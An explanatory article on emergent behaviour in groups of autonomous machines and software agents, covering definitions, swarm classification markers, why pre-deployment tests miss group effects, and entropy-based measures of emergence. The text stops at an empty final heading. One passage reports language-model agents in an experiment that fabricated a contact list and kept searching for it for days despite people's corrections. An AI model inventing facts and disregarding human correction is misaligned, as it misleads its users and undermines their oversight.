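# Detecting and evaluating emergent behaviour of autonomous systems in operation

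## What is emergent behaviour in a system of autonomous components?

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions among its components and their environment and belongs to no component alone. In a textbook case, one ticket-booking program reserves the customer's money and then the seat, while another reserves the seat and then the money. Each locks whatever it is working on so that nothing else can change it. Either program runs without trouble when only copies of it are running. When both kinds run together, eventually the first holds the money and waits for the seat while the second holds the seat and waits for the money. Both then wait forever, which programmers call a deadlock. Neither program breaks its own rules or contains an instruction to halt permanently, and either would pass a test on its own. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor can get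 stuck in a similar way if each has a rule to give way.

Systems engineers have long described emergence in similar terms. *Emergence*, an article in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, uses Peter Checkland's definition, in which emergent properties are "meaningful only when attributed to the whole, not to its parts". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies this idea to groups of software agents and adds that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well, and that bad behaviour by components does not always produce a bad result.

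### Components, swarms, fleets and their surroundings

*Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) describes an example in which several city councils in one metropolitan area own autonomous drones. Normally, each drone flies for its own council. When a flood threatens, the available drones gather into a flock, fly to the danger zone and split into smaller flocks that each watch a part of it.

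Each drone is a component, meaning one autonomous unit. In other systems, a component may be a ground robot, a vehicle or a software agent. Together the drones form a system of systems, whose components are useful on their own and often have different owners or managers. Cavalcante and colleagues list five characteristics of such a system. Its components operate independently, their owners manage them independently, they are physically apart and exchange only information, the system changes as its components change, and its behaviour emerges from their local interaction. Independent management probably causes the most trouble in operation, because one council can update its drones overnight and nobody has the authority to stop it or the right to be told.

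A swarm is a group of components that coordinate through local sensing and communication, without a central controller. The flood drones are a swarm if each steers only by its nearest neighbours. Some people use the term more loosely. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) discusses a light show in which 400 drones draw a bird in the sky. Engineers tend to call this a swarm, but biologists tend not to because the drones follow someone else's plan. The show does not count as a swarm under the paper's own checklist.

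A fleet is a group of similar components that one organisation operates, often with shared software and remote staff. Driverless taxis are the standard example. The members of a fleet interact even if they do not coordinate, because they use the same streets and call on the same people for help.

The operational context of an autonomous system is the real conditions in which it is used. *Towards a Strategy for Supporting the Engineering of Contemporary Software Systems* (Motta, 2018) repeats a broad definition of context as any information that may help to characterise the situation of an entity. For autonomous machines, this includes place, traffic, weather, other machines, people, workload and software version. The operational design domain is a much shorter list of the stated conditions for which developers designed the system, such as daylight and wind below a certain speed. A drone's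 design domain may well cover wind and rain but leave out how many other councils' drones share the air, which is the kind of condition that group behaviour depends on.

### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), the philosopher Bedau distinguished three kinds of emergence. The broadest is nominal emergence, in which the whole has a property of a kind that no part could have. A cup of water is fluid, for example, though a single molecule cannot be. Nearly everything with parts has such a property, and it is often easy to explain. The points of a circle have no shape, but anyone who knows that they all lie at the same distance from a centre can work out that they form a circle. Philosophers call a property that follows this easily "resultant".

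Weak emergence adds the condition that the property can be derived from the full facts about the parts, but only by simulation, that is, by working through every interaction step by step. Bedau illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Running the game is the only way to find out whether a pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino will grow forever. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, and its remains fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells. By contrast, if the rule brought every cell to life at every step, the result could be predicted without simulation, so it would not be weakly emergent.

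Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

Engineers deal with weak emergence, because robots and software agents run on code and hardware, and nothing suggests that putting fifty of them together adds a new law of nature. Replaying a complete record of the components, their rules and their surroundings would reproduce the group behaviour, so an investigator can hope to trace it to a cause. But for a system that is open to its surroundings, Bedau counts everything that enters or leaves among the facts to be recorded, along with any chance events, and nobody has such a complete record of a city street.

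Bedau's definition is also stricter than most engineers need, because it requires even a calculator of unlimited speed to go through the steps one by one. But he allows for a range that includes looser cases, where a shortcut could reveal the property in principle but people have to simulate the system in practice. Engineers usually mean these looser cases when they call a behaviour weakly emergent.

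His variations on the Game of Life are also relevant to machines. When birth and survival both require exactly three living neighbours, every starting pattern soon collapses into a few still or blinking shapes, but when both require exactly two, disorder spreads across the grid from virtually any start. A small change to the rule each cell follows, comparable to a software update, can therefore completely change how the whole grid behaves. People learned these regularities by watching many runs, not by deriving them from the rules. This supports using a baseline, a record of a system's normal behaviour against which engineers compare new behaviour, because they can learn from experience what a group usually does even when they can't calculate it.

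### Expected or unexpected, beneficial or harmful

For practical purposes engineers sort emergent behaviour by two questions: did anyone expect it, and does it help or hurt?

| | Beneficial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | Drones form the flock that their designers wanted | Deadlock, which programmers know about and design against |
| **Unexpected** | Researchers trying out rules in simulation come across a useful group pattern | The US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes, apparently because traders and trading programs reacted to one another |

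The lower right-hand cell holds the dangerous cases, and much of safety engineering consists of moving behaviour out of it. Deadlock was in that cell when it puzzled the people who ran the first computers that could execute several programs at once. By about 1970 they had a full explanation, and computing students now learn how to prevent it. Deadlock still arises by the same mechanism, but designers now look for it.

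Cavalcante and colleagues define emergent behaviour as unexpected, so they consider designing a system of systems an oxymoron, because the designer has to plan for behaviour that nobody can predict from the components. Bedau's definition avoids this difficulty because it does not require surprise. Under that definition, a flock that forms through local steering is still emergent after observers have come to expect it.

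Whether emergent behaviour is beneficial or harmful depends on the system's purpose. Darius and colleagues insist that people judge its effects at the level of the system and against the system's goal. For example, bunching together may suit drones on a transit flight but ruin a survey.

### From recorded data to a named behaviour

An analyst has to establish that a behaviour is happening before classifying it. Vega and Nowzari set out a procedure for this. It starts from recorded data P(t), the observable states (usually positions) of all N components over a period of time. The analyst processes the data into information about the whole group, Y = F(P), such as its average speed, its centre of mass and the area it covers. From this the analyst picks the few quantities that matter for the behaviour, the markers M = G(Y). The analyst then compares the markers with a region η that someone has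 chosen to define the behaviour. The group shows the behaviour for as long as M lies inside η.

Their worked example has six agents that circle a point. The agents sit evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and move anticlockwise at speed 1, so that a lap takes 2π, or about 6.3, seconds. At time t, agent i (with i running from 1 to 6) is at

(cos(iπ/3 + t), sin(iπ/3 + t)).

Vega and Nowzari print iπ/6 instead of iπ/3, which looks like a mistake. Their results assume that the six agents are evenly spaced around the circle, but iπ/6 would put them all in one half of it and move the centre of mass away from the middle.

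The average speed is then 1 and the centre of mass is (0, 0). The second marker, which they call circliness, compares the agents' distances from the centre of mass:

circliness = (largest distance − smallest distance) / smallest distance.

Every agent is at distance 1, so circliness is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. Despite the name, a lower value means a better circle. Vega and Nowzari define "milling" as an average speed above zero and a circliness of zero, and the six agents meet both conditions.

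The same data can be used to test for other behaviours. For "aggregation" (huddling together), the marker is compactness, which is 1 minus the share of the group's outline that the agents' bodies fill, and the definition requires a value of zero. If each agent is a disc of radius 0.05, the six bodies cover about 0.05 square units and the hexagon between their centres covers about 2.6. Compactness is then roughly 0.98, so the group is far from aggregating. For "diffusion" (spreading out evenly), the marker is 1 − e^(s/m), where m is the average distance from an agent to its nearest neighbour and s is the standard deviation of those distances. All six distances are equal, so s is 0 and the marker is also 0, as the definition requires. The group is therefore milling and diffusing at once, which the scheme allows.

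Real machines never reach a circliness of exactly zero. If one of the six agents drifts outward to a distance of 1.1, the centre of mass shifts slightly and circliness rises to about 0.09. Under the strict definition the milling has then stopped, though most people watching would still see a circle. In practice, somebody has to choose a threshold. In a simulation where the agents start from random positions, Vega and Nowzari count the group as milling only once circliness crosses their threshold, after about 100 seconds. They also point out that an observer may learn little from knowing that a system falls inside the region η if that region is very large.

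### Does emergence lie in the system or in the observer?

The markers are enough to establish that there is a circle, but not what causes it. Vega and Nowzari show that four different hidden causes can produce the same six trajectories.

In one version of a circling group, the agents are parts of a single rigid object, like the horses on a merry-go-round, and there is no emergence. In another, an outside force carries separate objects round. Each object's motion depends on its own position and not on the others', and Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence. In a third, six robots each have a sensor that outputs 1 if another robot is within a cone in front and 0 if not. Each robot moves forward at constant speed and turns as sharply as it can, one way on a 1 and the other way on a 0. The robots have no memory and no instruction about circles, but under the right conditions they form a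 circle, which is weak emergence. In the last version, the robots run a controller that engineers wrote to make them circle a target and keep a set angle between neighbours. Vega and Nowzari class this as weak emergence too, since the robots react to one another, but they do not call the group a swarm, because each robot's program already contains the group's goal.

An observer who knows only the positions cannot tell these cases apart. Vega and Nowzari conclude that the type of emergence depends entirely on what the observer perceives and knows, so two people watching the same system at the same time can disagree about whether emergence has occurred. An earlier view tied emergence only to resolution (how fine a difference the observer can make out) and scope (how much of the system the observer takes in). Vega and Nowzari add knowledge of the system's inner workings. Chalmers took a similar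 line in a 1990 note attached to his later paper, where he called emergence "a psychological property" that depends partly on how interesting people find the result and how hard it is for them to deduce.

Bedau takes the opposite view, that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut for some class of systems, people would change their minds about which properties are emergent, but the properties themselves would not have changed.

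The circling example supports Vega and Nowzari less than they claim. It shows that positions alone do not reveal a mechanism, but there is still a fact about the mechanism, since anyone who opened up one of the robots could find out which of the four versions was the true one. Vega and Nowzari nearly concede this when they agree that it makes little sense for a classification to shift whenever people learn more, and propose that researchers state the knowledge on which a classification rests. The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Vega and Nowzari call emergence weak when the components' movements depend on one another, while Bedau requires that no shortcut exists. If engineers can prove on paper that the purpose-built controller always ends in a circle, its circle is weakly emergent for Vega and Nowzari but merely resultant for Bedau.

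The dispute matters in practice because groups that look identical can react differently to a disturbance. If one member stops, the merry-go-round stops or breaks, while the loose objects drift on as before. The sensor robots begin to turn differently, and their circle may then re-form or fall apart. Predicting the reaction requires records of what each machine sensed and decided, as well as where it went. The term "unexpected" is also vague unless it is clear who did not expect the behaviour, and when.

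### Faults, unfamiliar inputs and "emergent abilities"

*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) gives the usual criterion for emergent behaviour, which is that nobody can ascribe it to any individual agent. Unexpected behaviour caused by a broken component fails this criterion. For example, a drone with a jammed motor veers off course whether or not other drones are near. Behaviour caused by an intact component's response to an unfamiliar input also fails. A driverless car that halts in front of a carnival float because its developers never prepared it for one would do so even with no other cars around. An investigator can therefore check whether the behaviour persists when the component is alone and receives the same inputs. A fault or a weakness in handling unfamiliar objects will persist, but a deadlock will not, because it requires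 at least two components.

In practice the categories overlap. One fault in an industrial plant can set off a flood of alarm messages. The network slows down, senders that receive no acknowledgement in time transmit again, and the extra messages slow the network further until it collapses. The collapse is a behaviour of the network, although the original fault was in one machine. Similarly, if a hundred cars in a fleet halt at the same kind of object because they run the same software, they share a single weakness. If the halted cars then block each other and overwhelm the remote staff with calls, the resulting jam is emergent.

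Researchers on large language models use "emergent abilities" in yet another sense, for skills that larger models show and smaller ones seem to lack. They disagree about how much these jumps are real and how much they result from the way the tests are scored. The word "emergent" is defensible here because a model consists of many simple units, and Chalmers counts networks of such units among his core examples of emergence. But as Bedau notes, emergence is always relative to a choice of levels. In a group of language-model agents, the components are the agents, so a skill that one agent already has when working alone is not emergent behaviour of the group.

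## Why do tests before deployment miss some of it?

Before a system goes into use, its developers usually test it against acceptance criteria, which are written conditions for passing, such as "the drone lands within a metre of its target". Such a test reveals harmful group behaviour only if the testers create the circumstances that produce it, run the test long enough and have a criterion that the behaviour violates. Even then, the result holds only for the component versions tested.

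### The number of combinations

To find the ticket-booking deadlock, a tester has to run the right pair of programs together. That is easy when there are only two, but n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows even faster. If 50 council drones all differ a little in software or equipment, and a test flight takes ten minutes, testing every pair once would take 1,225 flights, or about 204 hours.

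| Size of group | Groups among 10 drones | Groups among 50 drones | Time to fly every group of the 50 once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 1,225 | 8.5 days |
| 3 | 120 | 19,600 | 136 days |
| 4 | 210 | 230,300 | 4.4 years |

These times are for one flight per group, in one kind of weather and from one starting arrangement.

If the drones are identical, any pair can stand in for any other, so most of these flights are unnecessary. But identical drones can still be doing different things. If each one is taking off, cruising, turning, hovering or landing, 50 drones can be divided among those five activities in 316,251 ways, even ignoring their positions. Testing can work because most of those arrangements probably lead to much the same behaviour, but nobody knows beforehand which ones don't.

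### Choosing a few tests well

Design of experiments means choosing a small number of tests so that each yields as much information as possible. In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025) applied it to an uncrewed surface vessel from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The vessel receives a distress call and has to find the ship that sent it. All the tests ran in the company's simulator, which its engineers had calibrated against real-world tests.

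The researchers began with a measure of effectiveness, which shows whether the system does what its buyer needs. Their measure was whether the vessel detected the ship, so every run was either a success or a failure. They then listed twelve conditions that might matter, including wind, waves, visibility, camera resolution and the ship's distance from its reported position. Even with only two values for each condition, there are 4,096 combinations, of which they ran 16.

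The tests came from orthogonal arrays, which are small, balanced sets of test conditions. Three conditions, such as wind, that can each be low or high have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for a balanced set: low-low-low, low-high-high, high-low-high and high-high-low. Across these tests, any two conditions appear in each of their four combinations exactly once. A tester can therefore compare the runs in high wind with the runs in low wind, because each of the other conditions is low in half the runs and high in half the runs in both groups.

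To estimate how much each condition mattered, the team used linear regression, which predicts the result by adding up a separate contribution from each condition. Six of the twelve conditions had an effect. Haugen and colleagues consider the regression trustworthy because it accounted for 93% of the variation in the results. But a regression with twelve contributions and only 16 results would account for about 80% on average even if the results were pure chance, so the 93% is weaker support than it sounds.

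Next, they varied six conditions, each with five possible values, and tested 25 of the 15,625 combinations with each camera setting. The vessel missed the ship in one of the 25 runs with the low-resolution camera and in seven with the high-resolution camera. They then ran sets of eight tests around combinations where the company's experts were unsure of the outcome. With the high-resolution camera, six of the eight tests failed, including all four in which the ship was 3.55 km from its reported position.

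With the low-resolution camera, one of the eight tests failed. It still failed when the team shifted the conditions by 0.08% of their ranges, but passed when they shifted them by 0.16%. If the failure region is that narrow in every direction, a handful of tests should almost never hit one. Either the simulator has many such regions or this one is a quirk of the software, and the study does not establish which.

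The whole exercise took 259 tests, whereas testing every combination would have taken 52,315. According to Haugen and colleagues, starting from the default case and changing one condition at a time would have found none of the failures. But when they ran all 64 combinations for one of the sets of eight tests, they found 40 failing combinations, compared with six in the original eight, and saw that several conditions were acting jointly. The eight tests could not have shown this clearly. In them, the ship was far away exactly when either the wind or the waves were high but not both, so an effect of distance looks the same as a joint effect of wind and waves.

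This is a serious weakness in a search for emergent behaviour, which comes from things acting together. Haugen and colleagues themselves recommend the method for systems that are not safety-critical. They also use "emergent" broadly, for any combination of conditions that causes a counterintuitive failure. Their simulator had only one autonomous vessel, so the study examines how conditions combine but does not show the effect of adding more vessels.

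### Behaviour that no criterion covers

Detecting the ship was a clear criterion, but much group behaviour has no such criterion because nobody has anticipated it. In *Challenges in Detecting Emergent Behavior in System Testing*, Kjeldaas, Haugen and Syverud (2021) studied how a defence and aerospace company tests its systems after putting the parts together. The company ran test cases with acceptance criteria, some of them automated, and had experts review the data by hand.

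In slides published under the same title by INCOSE, a systems engineering society (2021), the researchers conclude that the experts' analysis detected emergent behaviour but testing against acceptance criteria did not. The analysis relied on the experts' unwritten knowledge, and the company also needed them for development. It therefore prioritised the analysis only in certain phases of a project, and unwanted behaviour was found late.

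Kjeldaas and colleagues explored two ways to automate the search for anomalies. One tracks a few numbers for the whole system, which takes few resources but gives little indication of which part caused an anomaly. The other checks every component at each new stage of development, which helps locate the cause but takes more resources. They thought the whole-system approach better suited the company they studied, but still expected to need experts. Because they studied only one company, their work shows how criteria can miss emergent behaviour but not how often this happens.

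Swarm researchers have tried to find behaviour that nobody asked for by searching for it in simulation. An ordinary evolutionary search tries out many robot programs, keeps those that do a task best, varies them and repeats. Novelty search keeps the programs whose group behaviour differs most from what has already turned up. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, describe the method. The software reduces each run to a short list of numbers, b, and gives it the score

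Novelty(b) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances from b to the k most similar behaviours in an archive of earlier runs. The first swarm that huddles together gets a high score. Once the archive is full of huddles, another one scores close to zero and the search moves on.

In 2018 Brown and other colleagues used five such numbers, including average speed and scatter, for robots with a one-bit sensor, like the circling robots described earlier. They found six behaviours, including milling, which was new for robots that simple. Mattson and Brown replaced the five numbers with a neural network that compares pictures of the robots' tracks. They also gave the robots a second sensor, and they found two more behaviours in their experiments.

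In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) mixed two programs in a swarm of 24 robots. Even with coarse steps between wheel speeds, this allows about 189 billion set-ups, which would take about 6,000 years to simulate at one per second. Each automatic search covered 5,000 of them. The experiments produced 23 behaviours in total, 18 of them new, including a "snake" in which a line of robots chases one or more others.

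Novelty search depends heavily on how the software measures difference. When Mattson and colleagues used a network trained on everyday images, random sampling did better than novelty search, because the search kept collecting patterns that the network measured as different but people found meaningless. The results improved when a person looked at the three most novel runs in each round. This found about 17 behaviours on average, compared with about 9 for the best automatic search, but the researchers themselves judged what was interesting.

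Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Mattson and Brown's method missed one of their two new patterns, which had appeared once in 160 random samples. Both studies used flat, simplified simulations, and finding a behaviour in them shows that it is possible, but not how likely or harmful it is. Both also varied the robots' programs. Someone testing a finished product would need to keep the programs fixed and vary the surroundings, which neither study did.

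### From simulation to real robots

A test site differs from the place where people will use the system, and a University of Bristol study gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked a swarm that fetches items in a public cloakroom. The robots wander at random until they find a carrier, then lift it and take it to a deposit area. They took the requirements from AERoS, a process for assuring the safety of swarms. No robot may enter a red zone at the fire exit, and no more than one may be in the amber strip around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the deposit area for over ten seconds, so in a swarm of five, a single robot doing so breaks the rule.

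The team made 1,000 runs in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one that used the same code as the real robots, and five trials with the robots. Each lasted 200 seconds. They also built formal models (mathematical descriptions) of the swarm and examined them with a model checker, a program that goes through every state a model can reach.

The robots broke the fire-exit rule at every level. The model checker also showed that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding collisions than doing their job, which could lead to livelock, where the robots keep moving but get nothing done. So checks before deployment can find emergent behaviour, at least when it breaks a written requirement.

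Each level gave a different measure of how bad the problem was. A robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 time steps in the model built from the simple simulator, 46 of 200 seconds in the detailed simulator, and 73 of 200 seconds with real robots. More than one robot was in the amber strip for 11 seconds in the detailed simulator and 44 seconds on the real floor. The detailed simulator was therefore least accurate on crowding, which depends most on how the robots interact, although ten runs and five trials are too few to be sure of this.

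Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that add up over a run. They suggest that the gap might shrink over many trials, which they could not run. But averaging over more trials would reduce only the random part of the gap, not any error that the simulator makes in the same direction every time.

The agreement on the fire exit is also weaker evidence than it seems. The team built the formal models from the simulation data, so the two were almost bound to agree. All of this evidence concerns five robots and three carriers in a space 3.7 metres square, while the cloakroom is meant for events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

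### Slow behaviour and later changes

Some behaviour needs more time than a test allows. Vega and Nowzari's simulated robots took about 100 seconds to form their circle, so a one-minute test would have ended too early. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a slower case. In a public experiment called AI Village, language-model agents share files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The other agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A test that puts one question to one agent might catch the invention but could not show the search that followed.

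Tests also go out of date. Defence and aerospace systems stay in service so long that manufacturers have to modify parts of them, and Kjeldaas and colleagues point out that each change requires a new check of the whole system. A fleet halfway through a software update is in effect a mixed swarm, because its robots run different software. Mattson and colleagues found that most of the mixed-swarm behaviours they observed combined two behaviours that uniform swarms already show. But they doubt that an engineer would have foreseen the interaction in a few cases, such as the "flail", in which huddling robots knock a line of others around them. Testing the old and new versions separately would not show how they behave together.

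### Safe components in an unsafe system

Reid and colleagues argue that agents can each pass their own safety tests and still form an unsafe system. They give three reasons: some kinds of failure arise only when agents interact, these failures cannot be divided among individual agents, and one agent's mistake can spread or grow as others act on it.

In one example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Testing the chatbot and booking agent separately would miss this error, because the summary is accurate and the assumption normally works.

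Extra agents that check each other's work may help less than their separate test results suggest. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A system that accepts any answer two models agree on will therefore fail to catch many shared errors. Testing each model separately does not reveal this overlap because it measures only that model's error rate.

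The deadlock proves that safe components can be unsafe together. It is harder to say how often this happens. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. Component tests are therefore still worth doing, but they cannot replace a test of the assembled system. For that test, the report recommends starting with few agents in a closed environment, adding more gradually, and deliberately introducing faults, such as delayed replies or corrupted messages, to see whether the system keeps them from spreading.

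### Would better simulation close the gap?

Simulation addresses several of these difficulties, so one option is for developers to simulate the whole system in more detail. A simulator can do a thousand runs where hardware allows five, it can cover long periods of operation, and nobody gets hurt. Software agents can run their real code in a closed copy of their environment. In the Bristol study, moving from the simple simulator to the detailed one closed just over half the gap between the simulated red-zone figure and the figure for real robots.

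But the Bristol team made only ten runs in the detailed simulator, and a developer with a limited budget can cover more combinations only by simulating each in less detail. Reid and colleagues add that it is hard to decide where the system ends, that agents adapt to one another, and that testers must repeat every run because results vary by chance. Researchers therefore simplify, so what they evaluate differs greatly from what happens in use.

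Even a more detailed simulation also leaves out whatever its developers do not know. A council could simulate its own drones perfectly and still omit a neighbouring council's drones, or include them running last month's software. The case for simulation is therefore strongest where one organisation owns every component and controls the surroundings, as in a closed warehouse, and much weaker on a city street. Even in the closed Bristol arena, simulation was better at showing that a rule would be broken than at showing how often.

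*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the report that Reid and colleagues build on, proposes testing in increasingly realistic stages, each checking the assumptions of the one before. If the results disagree, as they did in Bristol, the developers should find out why before moving to the next stage. Even a pilot with real users can mislead, because people may supervise it more closely than the full system, and their corrections can hide coordination problems that appear once they supervise less.

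## How can emergence be measured in recorded behaviour?

A complete record of a group of drones, whether from a simulation, a pilot trial or ordinary use, contains the position and heading of every drone at every moment and every message they exchanged. An observer can use Vega and Nowzari's markers to check this record for a behaviour that someone has already defined, such as milling. But behaviour that tests missed often has no definition yet, so researchers have looked for more general measures of how organised a group is. Most of these come from information theory, which engineers first developed for data transmission.

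### Entropy and the growth of order

Entropy measures uncertainty about a value that someone has not yet seen. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty that the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. If p₁ is the share of drones with one heading, p₂ the share with another, and so on, the entropy of the headings is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Suppose that two of eight drones fly north, two east, two south and two west. Finding the heading of a randomly chosen drone then takes two yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it north or east?" and "Is it north or south?" The entropy formula also gives −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. A minute later, seven drones fly north and one flies east. The entropy has fallen to −⅞ log₂ ⅞ − ⅛ log₂ ⅛, or about 0.54 bits, because the guess "north" is now right for seven of the eight drones.

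Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006), in *Quantitative Emergence*, describe emergence as the formation of order from disorder through self-organisation. They point out that people watching such a system can intuitively tell whether emergence is taking place, but a machine needs a numerical measure. Their measure is the drop in entropy, which for the eight drones is 2 − 0.54, or about 1.46 bits.

Entropy also drops when the observer records less detail. Suppose the eight drones start with eight different headings, and the first record sorts them into eight compass directions. The entropy is then 3 bits. If a later record sorts the same headings into only four directions, the entropy is 2 bits, although no drone has turned. Mnif and Müller-Schloer therefore subtract the part of the drop that comes from the change of view:

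emergence = (H before − H after) − ΔH(view).

If seven of the drones have also turned north by the later record, the total drop is 3 − 0.54 = 2.46 bits. One bit of that comes from the coarser record, so the emergence is again 1.46 bits. With complete records, the analyst can easily correct for the coarser record by sorting the old headings into the new categories and recalculating their entropy.

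The method is simple and needs little data, but the result depends heavily on which quantity the analyst chooses. In Vega and Nowzari's example, six agents circle a point and always have six different headings. Sorted into six equal sectors, the headings have the maximum entropy of 2.58 bits, so a perfect circle counts as complete disorder by this measure. The agents' distances from the centre are all the same, so the entropy of the distances is zero.

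Small groups can also look orderly by chance. If eight drones each pick one of four directions at random, the average entropy is about 1.7 bits rather than 2, because the picks rarely come out even. A drop of 0.3 bits from the even case is therefore not evidence of coordination. The calculation also can't show whether the order came from within the group, because the drop would also have been 1.46 bits if an operator had told seven drones to fly north.

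### What one part reveals about another

To look for interaction, an analyst has to compare components with one another, or with the group, over time. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about one quantity disappears when someone learns another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. If two drones each fly in one of four directions and always match, each heading has 2 bits of entropy and so does the pair, so the mutual information is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. If they choose independently, the pair has 4 bits of entropy and the mutual information is zero.

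In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) treat the mutual information between two parts as the strength of the evidence for a model in which the parts are linked. They stress that it does not imply that one part is sending anything to the other. Two drones that never communicate would still have mutual information if the same gusts turned them both.

With more than two quantities, the information can overlap or combine. Mediano and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of eyes. Someone who closes either eye still sees colour, so information about colour is redundant: each eye supplies it. Stereoscopic depth requires both eyes, so that information is synergistic. There may also be unique information that only one eye supplies. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the total is

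I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Synergy is the part that comes closest to the old idea of a whole that is greater than the sum of its parts.

### A group that predicts its own future

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) built a definition of emergence on this breakdown in *Reconciling emergences*. They call a marker causally emergent if it carries information about the group's future that no single component carries. They proved that a group can have such a marker if and only if its components carry synergistic information about what the group does next.

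Calculating the synergy directly is hard, so analysts usually calculate a simpler score, Ψ (psi). Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, give it in a form that amounts to

Ψ = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)].

V is the marker's present value, V′ is its value a moment later, and X₁ to Xₙ are the present states of the n components. The score is the information V provides about V′, minus the sum of the information each component provides about V′. A score above zero is enough to establish causal emergence in this sense, but a score of zero or below is inconclusive.

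In Rosas and colleagues' simplest example, a set of random bits tends to keep its parity, meaning whether the number of ones is even or odd. Two drones can stand in for two bits. At every step, both choose at random to fly high or low, but if their heights matched each other at the previous step they must match again, and if they differed they must differ again. The marker is whether the heights match.

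Whether the drones' heights match now determines whether they will match next time, so I(V; V′) is 1 bit. One drone's height gives no information about whether they will match, because the other is equally likely to be high or low. Both terms to subtract are therefore zero, and Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. An analyst who studied each drone's track separately would see only random heights and miss the one regularity in the record.

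In Rosas and colleagues' version, the parity stays the same at each step with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90%, the score falls to about 0.53 bits. At 50% the score is zero, because the current parity then doesn't help predict the next one.

They also distinguish two ways a marker can have this predictive power. The matching heights are a case of "causal decoupling", in which the marker predicts itself but not what any one component will do. In "downward causation", the marker predicts what a particular component will do. For example, one drone might fly high at the next step whenever the two heights match now, and low otherwise. Despite the term's name, a simulation of the two drones and their rules would reproduce the whole effect.

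### Counting the same information ten times

The score works poorly for large groups whose members behave alike. Suppose ten drones all fly high or all fly low, with equal probability, and never change height. The marker V is their common height. Its current value perfectly predicts its future value, so I(V; V′) is 1 bit. Each drone's current height also perfectly predicts that future value, so the formula subtracts the same bit ten times, giving Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

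Zero would be the right answer here, since any one drone reveals everything that the group does. Double counting is a bigger problem when it hides another pattern. Suppose each of the ten drones also has a lamp. The lamps switch on and off at random, except that whether the number of lit lamps is even or odd never changes. A marker that combines the common height with this parity carries 2 bits about its own future. Each drone still reveals 1 bit, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8 bits, and the parity goes undetected.

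Sas and colleagues correct for this by adding back what the formula subtracted too often. The first correction is

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × R,

where R is the information about V′ that all n components share. In both examples R is 1 bit and n − 1 is 9. The ten identical drones now score −9 + 9 = 0, and the drones with lamps score −8 + 9 = 1 bit, which is exactly the parity. Further corrections deal with information that nine of the ten components share, then eight, and so on. Each one makes the result more accurate but takes more calculation.

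Sas and colleagues tried this on "boids", simulated birds that follow Craig Reynolds's three rules: move towards the centre of the flock, line up with neighbours, and avoid hitting them. They ran 20 simulations of ten boids at each of three strengths of the avoidance rule, and used the flock's centre of mass as the marker.

| Strength of avoidance | What the boids do | Average Ψ | Average Ψ after the first correction |
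|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Circle in a rigid group | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | Move as a loose, changeable flock | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | Move almost at random | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |

Before the correction, the most obviously coordinated group was the only one that failed the test. The next data came from films of ten ayu (Japanese sweetfish) swimming in a shallow tank. The uncorrected score averaged −0.01 across six recordings, although the fish visibly swim as a school. The first correction raised the average to 0.98. There was no sign of downward causation before or after the correction.

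The ranking of the boids is less secure than it appears in the table. If the analyst applies every correction, the rigid group scores higher than the loose flock, so the ranking depends on how many corrections are applied. Sas and colleagues want a finer range of settings and other kinds of movement tested before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

### Positive scores without interaction

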